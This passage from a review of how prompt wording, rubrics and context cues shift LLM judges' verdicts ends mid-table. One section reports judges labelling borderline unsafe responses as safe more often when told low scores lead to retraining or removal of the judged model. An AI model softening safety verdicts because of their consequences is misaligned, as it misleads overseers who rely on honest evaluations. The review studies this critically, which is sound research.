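A prompt can change a judge's errors by moving its *threshold*, meaning how good an answer must be to pass. It can also change the judge's *discrimination*, meaning how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. Raising the threshold means fewer bad answers pass but more good answers fail. If discrimination gets worse, no threshold can return both error rates to their earlier levels.

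Signal detection theory, a statistical method from psychology, measures the two separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models that received safe and unsafe requests. These models were answering requests, not judging texts, so the study illustrates the distinction without showing how judges behave. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then:

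d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The researchers varied how clearly the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, described the desired behavior. The vaguest version only named a priority, while the clearest gave concrete conditions and a default for uncertain cases. From the vaguest to the clearest, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ stayed about the same, at 2.36 and 2.41. Under the assumptions of the signal detection model, these averages correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe and 4.6% of safe requests with the vaguest prompt, and about 80% and 5.8% with the clearest. A test with only unsafe requests would have made the clearest prompt seem to improve the language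 model's ability to recognize danger.

Between Vaugrante and Hagendorff's prompts, wrong passes fell by 81 while wrong fails rose by 150, which looks largely like a higher threshold for passing answers. The rise in total errors does not by itself show that the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a higher threshold can also raise the total, particularly when the prompt changes what counts as a correct answer.

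### The order and numbering of a rubric

When a rubric describes each score, the judge chooses from a list, and an option's position can affect the choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download). They listed the rubric's five scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge unaffected by the order would choose each position 20% of the time.

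When rating news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often. Since the prompts were the same, a correction that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate texts per prompt, once using scores from the normal order and once using averages over the ten orders. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Besides position preference, tie-breaking probably contributed, because whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often leave candidates tied and averaging separates them. The top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position preference.

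For five of the six judges, position preference was weakest on rubrics with three or five options. Gemma 3 27B's preference was about twice as strong with nine options as with five. This is a reason to avoid long lists of described scores, but not to avoid a scale from 0 to 100, which has no such list. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the position effect by about a third.

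When a single prompt asked for scores on four or six criteria, the average score for a criterion also changed with its position in the list. The gap between its highest and lowest averages was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and it reached 0.80 for Qwen 3.5 9B. A study comparing a text's coherence with its fluency could therefore mistake an effect of list order for a difference between the two qualities.

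The numbers on a rating scale can also affect a judge's scores, even when the descriptions stay the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric but kept the description of each level, so a description labeled 5 might now be labeled 1. After converting the scores back, it compared the agreement between the two versions with the agreement between two identical runs. Reversal did not improve agreement in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it affected every judge to some extent.

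Scores seem less sensitive to changes in a rubric when the rubric is simple. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with rubrics whose criteria were reversed or whose wording was paraphrased. Scores shifted more under methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than under a method that first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusted the scores. The gap between methods was smaller for short rubrics with clear criteria.

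### Whether a judge follows the definition it receives

A judge can be accurate without applying the researcher's definitions. The model already associates a category name such as "rally" with certain events, and it may label text by that association instead of the definition provided. Normal testing doesn't reveal this, because the name and the definition usually lead to the same answer.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached each definition to a different category name, so the definition of a march might appear under "rally". On news reports of U.S. protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions 10.8% of the time and the categories' original meanings 55.8% of the time. On sentences from party platforms, which had 49 categories, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, followed the new definitions on 24.5%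 of a sample of 200 protest reports and the original meanings on 57.0%.

These are old or small models, and few researchers would deliberately define a rally as a march. In practice, the danger is that a technical definition differs from everyday usage. If a study defines "violence" to include threats, a judge may keep applying the ordinary meaning and still score well, because most texts would get the same label under either definition.

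Examples had a stronger effect than definitions. In another test, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories and added labeled examples similar to the text being classified. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B's weighted F1 (a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1), scored against the new definitions, was 0.39 when the examples kept their old labels and 0.79 when the labels matched the new definitions. A researcher who revises a codebook but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore still measure the old categories. The relevance of the examples also mattered, since randomly chosen ones lowered performance in all 12 comparisons.

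Judges can also ignore a change to the criterion itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), unrelated to the similarly titled 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, tested judges on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark by reversing the meaning of each criterion while leaving the conversation and response unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. The small model Mistral 7B wrote the reversed criteria, and although researchers checked them by hand, some awkward negations may have contributed to the low rates.

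In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu changed the graded answers but not the rubrics. On HealthBench and WildBench, another benchmark that grades open-ended answers with rubrics, scores fell sharply as they negated more of the sentences. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The cause may be the rubric rather than the judge, because a rubric that only lists the facts a medical answer must contain gives the judge no reason to deduct points for padding.

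### Short or detailed prompts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts. Their sentiment and correctness results support this, because longer prompts cost more to run and barely improved agreement or accuracy. Their toxicity results don't support it, because the average error per sentence fell from 0.68 points with the short prompt to 0.50 with the long one, and the share of designs with a bias above 0.2 points fell from 45% to 15%.

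Much of the reduction in bias came from correcting the problem with the −3 to 3 scale. Excluding that scale, the average bias was 0.14 points with the short prompt and 0.11 with the long one. The scale accounts for less of the effect on individual sentences. Changing the level of detail shifted the error per sentence by an average of 0.12 points with that scale included and 0.10 without it.

Detail probably helped with toxicity because toxicity needed more explanation than correctness or sentiment. The correctness task came with an answer key, and people agree more about sentiment. The long prompt described every point on the scale, as the human raters' instructions had, and its examples showed the judge how people had used the scale.

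Rubrics can also help when answers differ only slightly. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) compares medical answers with nearly identical altered versions. Without a rubric, the judge often gave both the same score. With rubrics, it distinguished them better, but it still scored the original higher in fewer than 40% of pairs.

More elaborate procedures are harder to justify. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five designs for the research organization RAND:

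- A single prompt contains the task and a rubric that describes each score.
- In metaprompting, a model rewrites that rubric in more detail.
- A list of items has the judge check each required item in a separate call, then adds up the results.
- In criteria decomposition, a model divides the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- DSPy, a software tool, searches for a better prompt using artificial examples.

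The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from expert scores as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. Dev and colleagues used the list of items and criteria decomposition on different tasks.

| Task | Single prompt | Metaprompting | List or decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Harmful responses | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
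| DNA-ordering tasks | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The single prompt was best or nearly best on all four tasks, but it included a full rubric, so this result does not favor minimal prompts. The report's reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points for the single prompt is relative to weaker judge models that used the same kind of prompt, so it reflects the choice of model more than the prompt's design.

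Some of the automatically generated prompts may have failed. With DSPy, four of the five models had the same error on the DNA-ordering tasks, 0.188, probably because the prompt caused them to give nearly the same scores whatever the quality of the work. The large errors are therefore weak evidence against detailed rubrics that people have written and tested. The list of items also helped some weaker models. On the biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. The study included no reasoning models, and all five of its judges are now old.

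Splitting a rubric criterion into parts can change what a score means, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a criterion awards six points for mentioning three symptoms. An answer that mentions two gets nothing if the judge requires all three, but four points if each symptom is a separate criterion worth two points. If the judge had instead been giving full credit for partial answers, the split would lower the score from six to four. Criteria like this may be common. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a judge model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, as combining several requirements.

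A clearer rubric is not necessarily more valid. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with people. The judges may have converged on a reading of the rubric that people did not share. Researchers should therefore add detail that defines the construct, then check the judges' scores against human labels.

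### Whether a good prompt works for another model

If one recipe worked everywhere, researchers could test it once and reuse it. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, looked for such a recipe using 153 psychology essays from three British universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored the essays with 27 prompts, which combined three choices:

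- The criteria were absent, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- The prompt gave no information about typical grades, gave their distribution, or added a warning that models tend to avoid extreme scores.
- The model scored directly, assessed several qualities first, or chose a grade band and weighed the evidence for it.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in error between prompts each choice explained. For Gemini, the criteria explained 57%. For GPT, the scoring method explained 35%. For Claude, the scoring method explained 32% and the information about grades 24%. The other effects were not statistically significant.

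The best prompt for the same model also differed between universities. Gemini produced the lowest error at two universities, with the full rubric at one and no rubric at the other. Some combinations of model and prompt did worse than giving every essay the average mark. At one university, the typical error was 5.8 marks for the best combination, 10.9 for the worst, and 7.0 when every essay was given the average mark.

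That gap overstates what choosing a better prompt would achieve. It compares Gemini with Claude, so it includes differences between models. The researchers also picked the best and worst combinations on the same essays they used to measure them. The percentages are uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval for GPT's scoring method that runs from 8% to 60%, and an effect can be significant for one model but not another even if its size is similar in both. The study is good evidence against assuming that a prompt that works for one model will work for another, but it does not establish which kind of prompt each model needs.

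Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results are also a reason not to rely on one design. Five different models ranked first in at least one sentiment design, and six ranked first in at least one toxicity design. Averaging three judges that used different models, and could also use different prompts and scales, reduced the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When only the model varied, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge, and using more than three added little.

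## What happens when the prompt tells the judge about the author, the history or the stakes?

Besides grading instructions, a judge prompt often contains information about the text. It may name the author, mention that the text is a second draft, or say what will happen to the model that wrote it. To test whether such a cue affects the verdict, researchers keep the text fixed and add, remove or swap the cue. If verdicts change more than they would on a rerun of the same prompt, the cue is responsible.

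### The author's nationality

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 political, social and health topics, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

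When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 0.9. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average by 6.2 points out of 100. On the three international politics topics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

Even within international politics, the effect depended on the topic. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on the war in Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of statements, these figures imply an average drop of about 51 points on Taiwan's sovereignty. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which announced the journal version of the study in November 2025, gives 75 percent as the maximum drop on topics like Taiwan.

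DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason. It rated one statement in favor of Taiwanese independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favor of universal public healthcare 0.95 for "a person" and 0 for "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale think the models infer what the stated author ought to believe and then rate the statement against that. These examples are hand-picked, but the overall pattern fits this explanation. Ratings dropped sharply on topics where the Chinese government has a well-known position and did not visibly drop on environmental topics.

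The wording of the prompt may have contributed to these effects, because it called for agreement without specifying whose viewpoint the model should take. Nationality might have less influence when a judge rates the clarity of an argument, so the effects may not be the same size for ratings of quality.

Whether the author was a person or a machine mattered much less. Attributing statements to an unnamed language model, rather than giving no source, changed average agreement by less than one point for every judge. The 2023 judge prompt by Zheng and colleagues says that an AI assistant wrote the answer, but this probably does little harm to its validity.

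### The author's background

Cues can have more influence when the judge has to choose between two texts that the prompt describes differently. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence labelling each text, for example as written in 2025 or in 1950. The labels were made up, and each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

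The tables in the paper report a net shift:

shift = P(first text wins | labels a, b) − P(first text wins | labels b, a)

If a judge picks the first story in 80 of 100 pairs when that story is labeled "new" and in 9 when it is labeled "old", the shift is 71 points in favor of "new". The table shows the shifts for five of the judges on LitBench.

| Judge | New over old text | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated author | Old over young author |
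|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 29 |

The average size of the shift across all cues and judges was about 23 points on the stories and 18 on the factual answers. Labels for the author's gender moved the results by no more than 6 points, and in no consistent direction. Labels for ethnicity (Black or white) also had small, mixed effects.

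Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the net shift, as they did in Yorke's overall scores. The gender results are therefore evidence against a consistent preference for men or women, but some individual verdicts may still have depended on the label. With only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could also be due to chance.

Marioriyad and colleagues also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the cue. On the stories, the rate was 0% for author age with every judge and never exceeded 13% for any cue. On the factual answers, most judges rarely mentioned the labels, but Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of explanations and Qwen 3 in 57%. Both still favored the newer text by more than 30 points. The same two judges mentioned the ethnicity label in 25% and 46% of explanations, although it barely affected their choices. Whether an explanation mentions a cue therefore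 doesn't reliably show whether the cue affected the choice. The prompt also listed the chosen response before the reason, so the explanation may only justify a choice the judge had already made.

Some of these preferences may be defensible. A judge that cannot check a scientific explanation may do well to give weight to an author's expertise, and GPT-4o favored "expert" over "unknown source" by 18 points on the factual answers, compared with 7 points for "human" over "unknown source". But the verdict then partly measures the author's credentials, so a study that used such a judge to test whether experts write better explanations would get part of its answer from the label.

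In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) had older models grade identical student work labelled with different names, ethnic groups and genders. For each pair of groups, they calculated how often the work scored higher under one group's label than under the other's, and reported the largest figure. On essays, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored the Hispanic version above the Asian version 13.3% of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so 6.7% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the white version above the Asian version 6.7% of the time. On mathematics and coding, the largest differences between ethnic groups ranged from 0% to 8%, and none was significant at the 5% level.

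Picking the largest of several comparisons exaggerates the effect. The essay percentages are also all multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been only 30 essays, in which case 13.3% is four essays. GPT-4o's grades sometimes changed even when the researchers swapped one neutral placeholder for another, such as "XXXXX" for "[NAME]". However, the lower-scoring group in the largest essay comparison was Asian for all four models, which would be unlikely if the labels made no difference.

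### An earlier score

Many systems have a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and the record of earlier attempts may end up in the judge prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what this record does to the next score. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models rated these texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. There were three versions of the prompt:

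- The baseline contained the task, the answer and the rubric.
- The revision version added that the answer was a revision.
- The metadata version added that the answer was a revision, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text, but the judge was not told this. Each model rated each text 100 times per version at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 returned a usable score.

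The table compares the metadata version with the baseline. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, because 100 ratings of the same text provide little evidence about how a judge would treat other texts.

| Judge | Change in rating | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
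| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Ratings fell by more than the uncertainty in the estimates for seven of the eight judges, but the drop for Llama 3.3 70B was too small to matter. The average drop was 0.05 points on code review and between 0.28 and 0.34 points on the other three kinds of task.

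The design cannot separate anchoring on the prior score from other effects, because the metadata version also says that the text is a revision and gives an attempt number. Comparing it with the revision version does not solve the problem, since the attempt number and the layout still differ. In one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average rating was 5.00 with the baseline, 4.80 with the revision version and 4.36 with the metadata version, so mentioning a revision was enough to lower it somewhat. A cleaner test would keep the same layout and replace the prior score with an irrelevant number.

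All the prior scores were also below the acceptance threshold. Together with the word "revision", they imply that an earlier attempt failed, which might make a judge more critical regardless of the exact score. If judges were anchoring on the number, a high prior score should raise the rating, but the experiment did not include any high prior scores.

Comparisons within the metadata version show the effect of the prior score more clearly, because the surrounding text can stay the same while the score varies. In the creative writing task, GPT-4.1's ratings were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, its rating rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score, or about 0.8 points over the same range.

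Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 reviewed those 222 messages without metadata, it corrected 21.6%. Mentioning a revision left the rate about the same, at 23.0%, but metadata that included the old wrong label cut it to 11.3%.

For the 219 messages the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Verdicts that matched the suggested wrong label rose from 25 to 41, while other errors rose from 27 to 28. An attempt number might make a judge less accurate in general, but it would not explain why nearly all the additional errors matched the suggested label. This result is better evidence than the main experiment provides that the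 content of an earlier verdict influences the next one.

The researchers then tried adding two instructions to the prompt. One required the judge to analyze each criterion before scoring, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested GPT-4.1 on one summary and on the 219 messages.

| Prompt | Summary: rating without → with metadata | Change | Messages: accuracy without → with metadata | Change (points) |
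|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | −0.43 | 76.3% → 68.5% | −7.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | −0.63 | 68.0% → 62.6% | −5.5 |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | −0.46 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 0.0 |

On the summary, neither the reasoning nor the warning reduced the effect. Reasoning widened the gap, but only because it raised the rating without metadata. The rating with metadata was almost the same as under the standard prompt. With the warning, the rating no longer depended on the value of the prior score, but the presence of metadata still lowered it by nearly half a point.

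The warning worked better on the messages, where the estimated loss of accuracy disappeared. However, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. Reasoning lowered accuracy even without metadata. Results from one model, one summary and one set of messages are not enough to recommend adding either the warning or reasoning, and leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is simpler.

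### What the verdict will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told judges what would happen to the models they were judging. Three judges labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The baseline was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The others added a short passage, headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", about one of these consequences:

- Models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
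- Models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently removed from use.
- Models with consistently high safety scores would go out to millions of users.

The effects were largest on borderline responses, which Llama 3.3 70B had written to be subtly harmful or misleading. The table shows the share of these that each judge labeled unsafe under the baseline, and the change in percentage points with each consequence. HarmBench and WildGuard are collections of harmful or adversarial requests.

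| Requests | Judge | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| WildGuard | Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

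On HarmBench, every consequence stated in the prompt made every judge less likely to call a borderline response unsafe. This pattern did not hold on WildGuard. Across all four kinds of response in the study, from clearly safe to openly harmful, the share called unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench. On WildGuard, it fell in only 16 of 36 and rose in 13.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the results as reluctance to give a harsh verdict when the verdict has consequences. That would explain the results for the prompts about retraining and removal. It fits the third prompt less well. The prospect of releasing an unsafe model to millions of people should make a judge stricter, but this prompt produced the largest drop in the table. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers the same reluctance. The stakes may also be irrelevant, and a similar passage that didn't mention them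 would have had much the same effect. The experiment had no control prompt with a neutral passage of the same length, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

The 9.8-point drop is also less certain than it looks, because DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the researchers did not repeat the baseline to see how much its verdicts vary between runs. A drop can also be an improvement, as when Qwen's false alarms on clearly safe HarmBench responses fell from 10.0% to 7.3%.

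DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that the judge was thinking about the consequences, and found none. This agrees with the low rates that Marioriyad and colleagues found, but a count of exactly zero is suspicious. The search terms included ordinary words like "production" and "consequence", which one would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have missed matching text.

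### When context belongs in the prompt

Some background information makes a judge more accurate, so removing all of it from the prompt would be a mistake. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave judges information that the models under test did not have, such as reference answers, grading guidelines for particular kinds of question and descriptions of images. On RewardBench, guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4% and that of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%. With guidelines, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one without them. The gains were greater on a subset of difficult chat questions, where the larger model improved from 80.6% to 89.7%.

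Some of this gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the guidelines can teach the judge what this benchmark rewards. For the chat and safety questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro derived the guidelines from 20 rated examples per subset, and the judges applied them to the whole subset. For the hard chat and reasoning questions, the researchers wrote a guideline by hand.

The evidence for reference answers is stronger. Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, includes reference answers written by experts. Giving the judge these answers raised the correlation between its preferences and those of human raters by more than 0.20, more than any other kind of information did. Image descriptions raised it by up to 0.07 when there was no reference answer. The extra information also made human raters agree more with the average human rating, though they gained less than the models did.

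That last result suggests including information only if a competent human rater would need it to apply the definition of the construct. A rater judging whether a physics answer is correct needs either the solution or the ability to work it out, but does not need to know the author's nationality, an earlier draft's score, or whether the model that wrote the answer will be shut down.

The answer depends on the construct, so the same fact can belong in one prompt and not in another.

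| Information | Construct | Does the rater need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Correctness of a difficult calculation | Yes |
| Date of writing | Accuracy by current knowledge | No |
| Date of writing | Accuracy by the knowledge of the time | Yes |
| Student's age | Quality of an essay on a fixed scale | No |
| Student's age | Writing ability relative to age | Yes |
| Earlier score | Quality of the current draft | No |
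| Earlier draft | Improvement over the earlier draft | Yes |

The test is whether the rater needs the information, which is stricter than whether it would help predict the right verdict. An author's qualifications may well predict whether an answer is correct. But a rater can apply a definition of correctness without them, and including them lets the judge favor an answer without examining it. A reference solution is different because the judge still has to compare the answer with it.

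The same document often contains facts the judge needs and facts it does not. To decide whether medical advice is safe, a judge may need the patient's age and other medicines but not the patient's name or the doctor's reputation. The researcher can then include only the relevant facts in the prompt. Even if the prompt leaves out a fact about the author, however, the judge may guess it from the text and take it into account.

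Relevant context should sometimes change the verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes an experiment that gives safety judges short explanations of regional expressions, or of terms too recent for the judge's training data. The explanation doesn't change whether a request is harmful, but a judge that had misinterpreted the request should change its verdict after receiving it. Researchers should check whether such explanations make verdicts more accurate, whereas any systematic change caused by stating an author's nationality is a defect.

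Information that passes the test can still have unwanted effects. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on whether a response broke a rule when they saw only that rule and when they saw the full set containing it, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for model behavior. Depending on the judge, showing the full set shifted verdicts significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always toward finding fewer violations. A human rater might need the full set too, because one rule can limit another. But the shift also affected rules meant to be absolute, including one about preventing imminent real-world harm. If the researcher intends a rule to hold without exception, it may be better to give that rule its own prompt.

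## Do extra questions in the same prompt change the verdict?

Studies often need several judgments of the same text. A researcher comparing summaries may want scores for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and one coding tweets may want each tweet's topic, stance and tone. *Joint elicitation* means asking for all of these in one call to the model. *Separate elicitation* means making one call for each. Joint elicitation is cheaper because the model processes the text only once, but each question becomes part of the context for the others.

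### How one field can affect another

Here is a joint prompt for judging a summary of a news article:

> Read the article and the summary. Rate the coherence of the summary from 1 to 10. Then rate its factual consistency with the article from 1 to 10. Return the two scores in that order.

For separate elicitation, the researcher sends the article and summary twice, with a different prompt each time:

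> Read the article and the summary. Rate the coherence of the summary from 1 to 10. Return the score.

> Read the article and the summary. Rate the factual consistency of the summary with the article from 1 to 10. Return the score.

Suppose the summary is accurate but badly organized, and the judge gives it a 4 for coherence. With the joint prompt, that 4 is in the model's context when it generates the consistency score, and may lower that score. Separate prompts avoid this because the coherence score isn't in the context when the model rates consistency.

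In symbols, let a be the coherence score and b the consistency score. Let s be the joint prompt together with the texts, and s₁ and s₂ the two separate prompts with the same texts. Then:

Joint: P(a, b) = P(a | s) × P(b | s, a)

Separate: P(a, b) = P(a | s₁) × P(b | s₂)

The judge gives the coherence score first, so that score cannot depend on b. It can still depend on the request for b, which is in s but not in s₁. For example, the judge might stop deducting coherence points for factual errors when those errors have their own field.

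Reasoning models may work out every score in the reasoning they write before the answer, so the order of the fields in the answer may differ from the order in which they set the scores.

An experiment can measure the effect of the request by comparing the first field of a joint prompt with the same field in its own call. It can measure the effect of an earlier answer by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only that answer. Most of the studies below compare complete joint and separate prompts, so they measure the two effects combined.

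### Scores that rise and fall together

The best-known demonstration is *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024). It used SummEval, a dataset with 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles and expert ratings of every summary. GPT-4 scored each summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, from 1 to 10 in a single output.

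Coherence is supposed to measure how well the sentences fit together, and consistency whether the facts match the article. GPT-4's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' ratings. Squaring these correlations shows that one score predicted 96% of the variation in the other for GPT-4 and 10% for the experts. GPT-4's second score therefore added almost no information to the first.

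This comparison doesn't prove that the first score caused the second, because there was no control in which GPT-4 scored the two qualities separately, and it might have failed to distinguish them even then. The experts also gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency. Such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues tested the effect of position more directly by moving coherence from first to fourth place in the list. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, to measure how well GPT-3.5's scores matched the experts'.

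| Position of coherence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (τ) | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.368 |

Agreement was lower in the later positions, as expected if earlier scores interfered with later ones. But the drop was modest, and agreement was slightly higher in the fourth position than in the third. Both models date from 2023, so these results are better evidence that such an effect can occur than of its size in current models.

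Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran the missing control with newer models. Six low-cost judges scored 125 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, first all in one call and then in a separate call for each competency. The study measured *halo*, the tendency for a general impression of a text to influence the scores for its separate qualities. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between scores is legitimate. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, then measured the remaining correlation.

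Separate calls roughly halved the median of this remaining correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16, and lowered the correlation for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study's main hypotheses, so the result is exploratory, but it supports using separate calls to reduce the correlation. Some correlation remained, probably because a judge can form the same general impression of an essay in each of the five calls.

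Halo is also an old problem with human raters. People and models both scored individual traits on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the model judges had a median halo of 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. These figures depend heavily on the statistical model, since an analysis of the human raters alone put their halo between 0.00 and 0.26. Sunkavalli therefore regards the comparison as unresolved. Still, correlations between human scores may contain halo, so researchers should be careful about using them as the standard for a judge.

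### Shifts in the scores themselves

Extra questions can also raise or lower a score. Camuffo and colleagues had four models score one description of a business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team, finances and competitive advantage. Each model did this 30 times with all ten criteria in one prompt and 30 times with a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers then repeated the single-prompt version with the criteria in a different order.

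They measured the difference between two sets of 30 scores with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. The table shows the average of this distance over the ten criteria, and the number of criteria on which the mean scores differed significantly at the 5% level.

| Model | Joint vs. separate: distance | Significant | Reordered criteria: distance | Significant |
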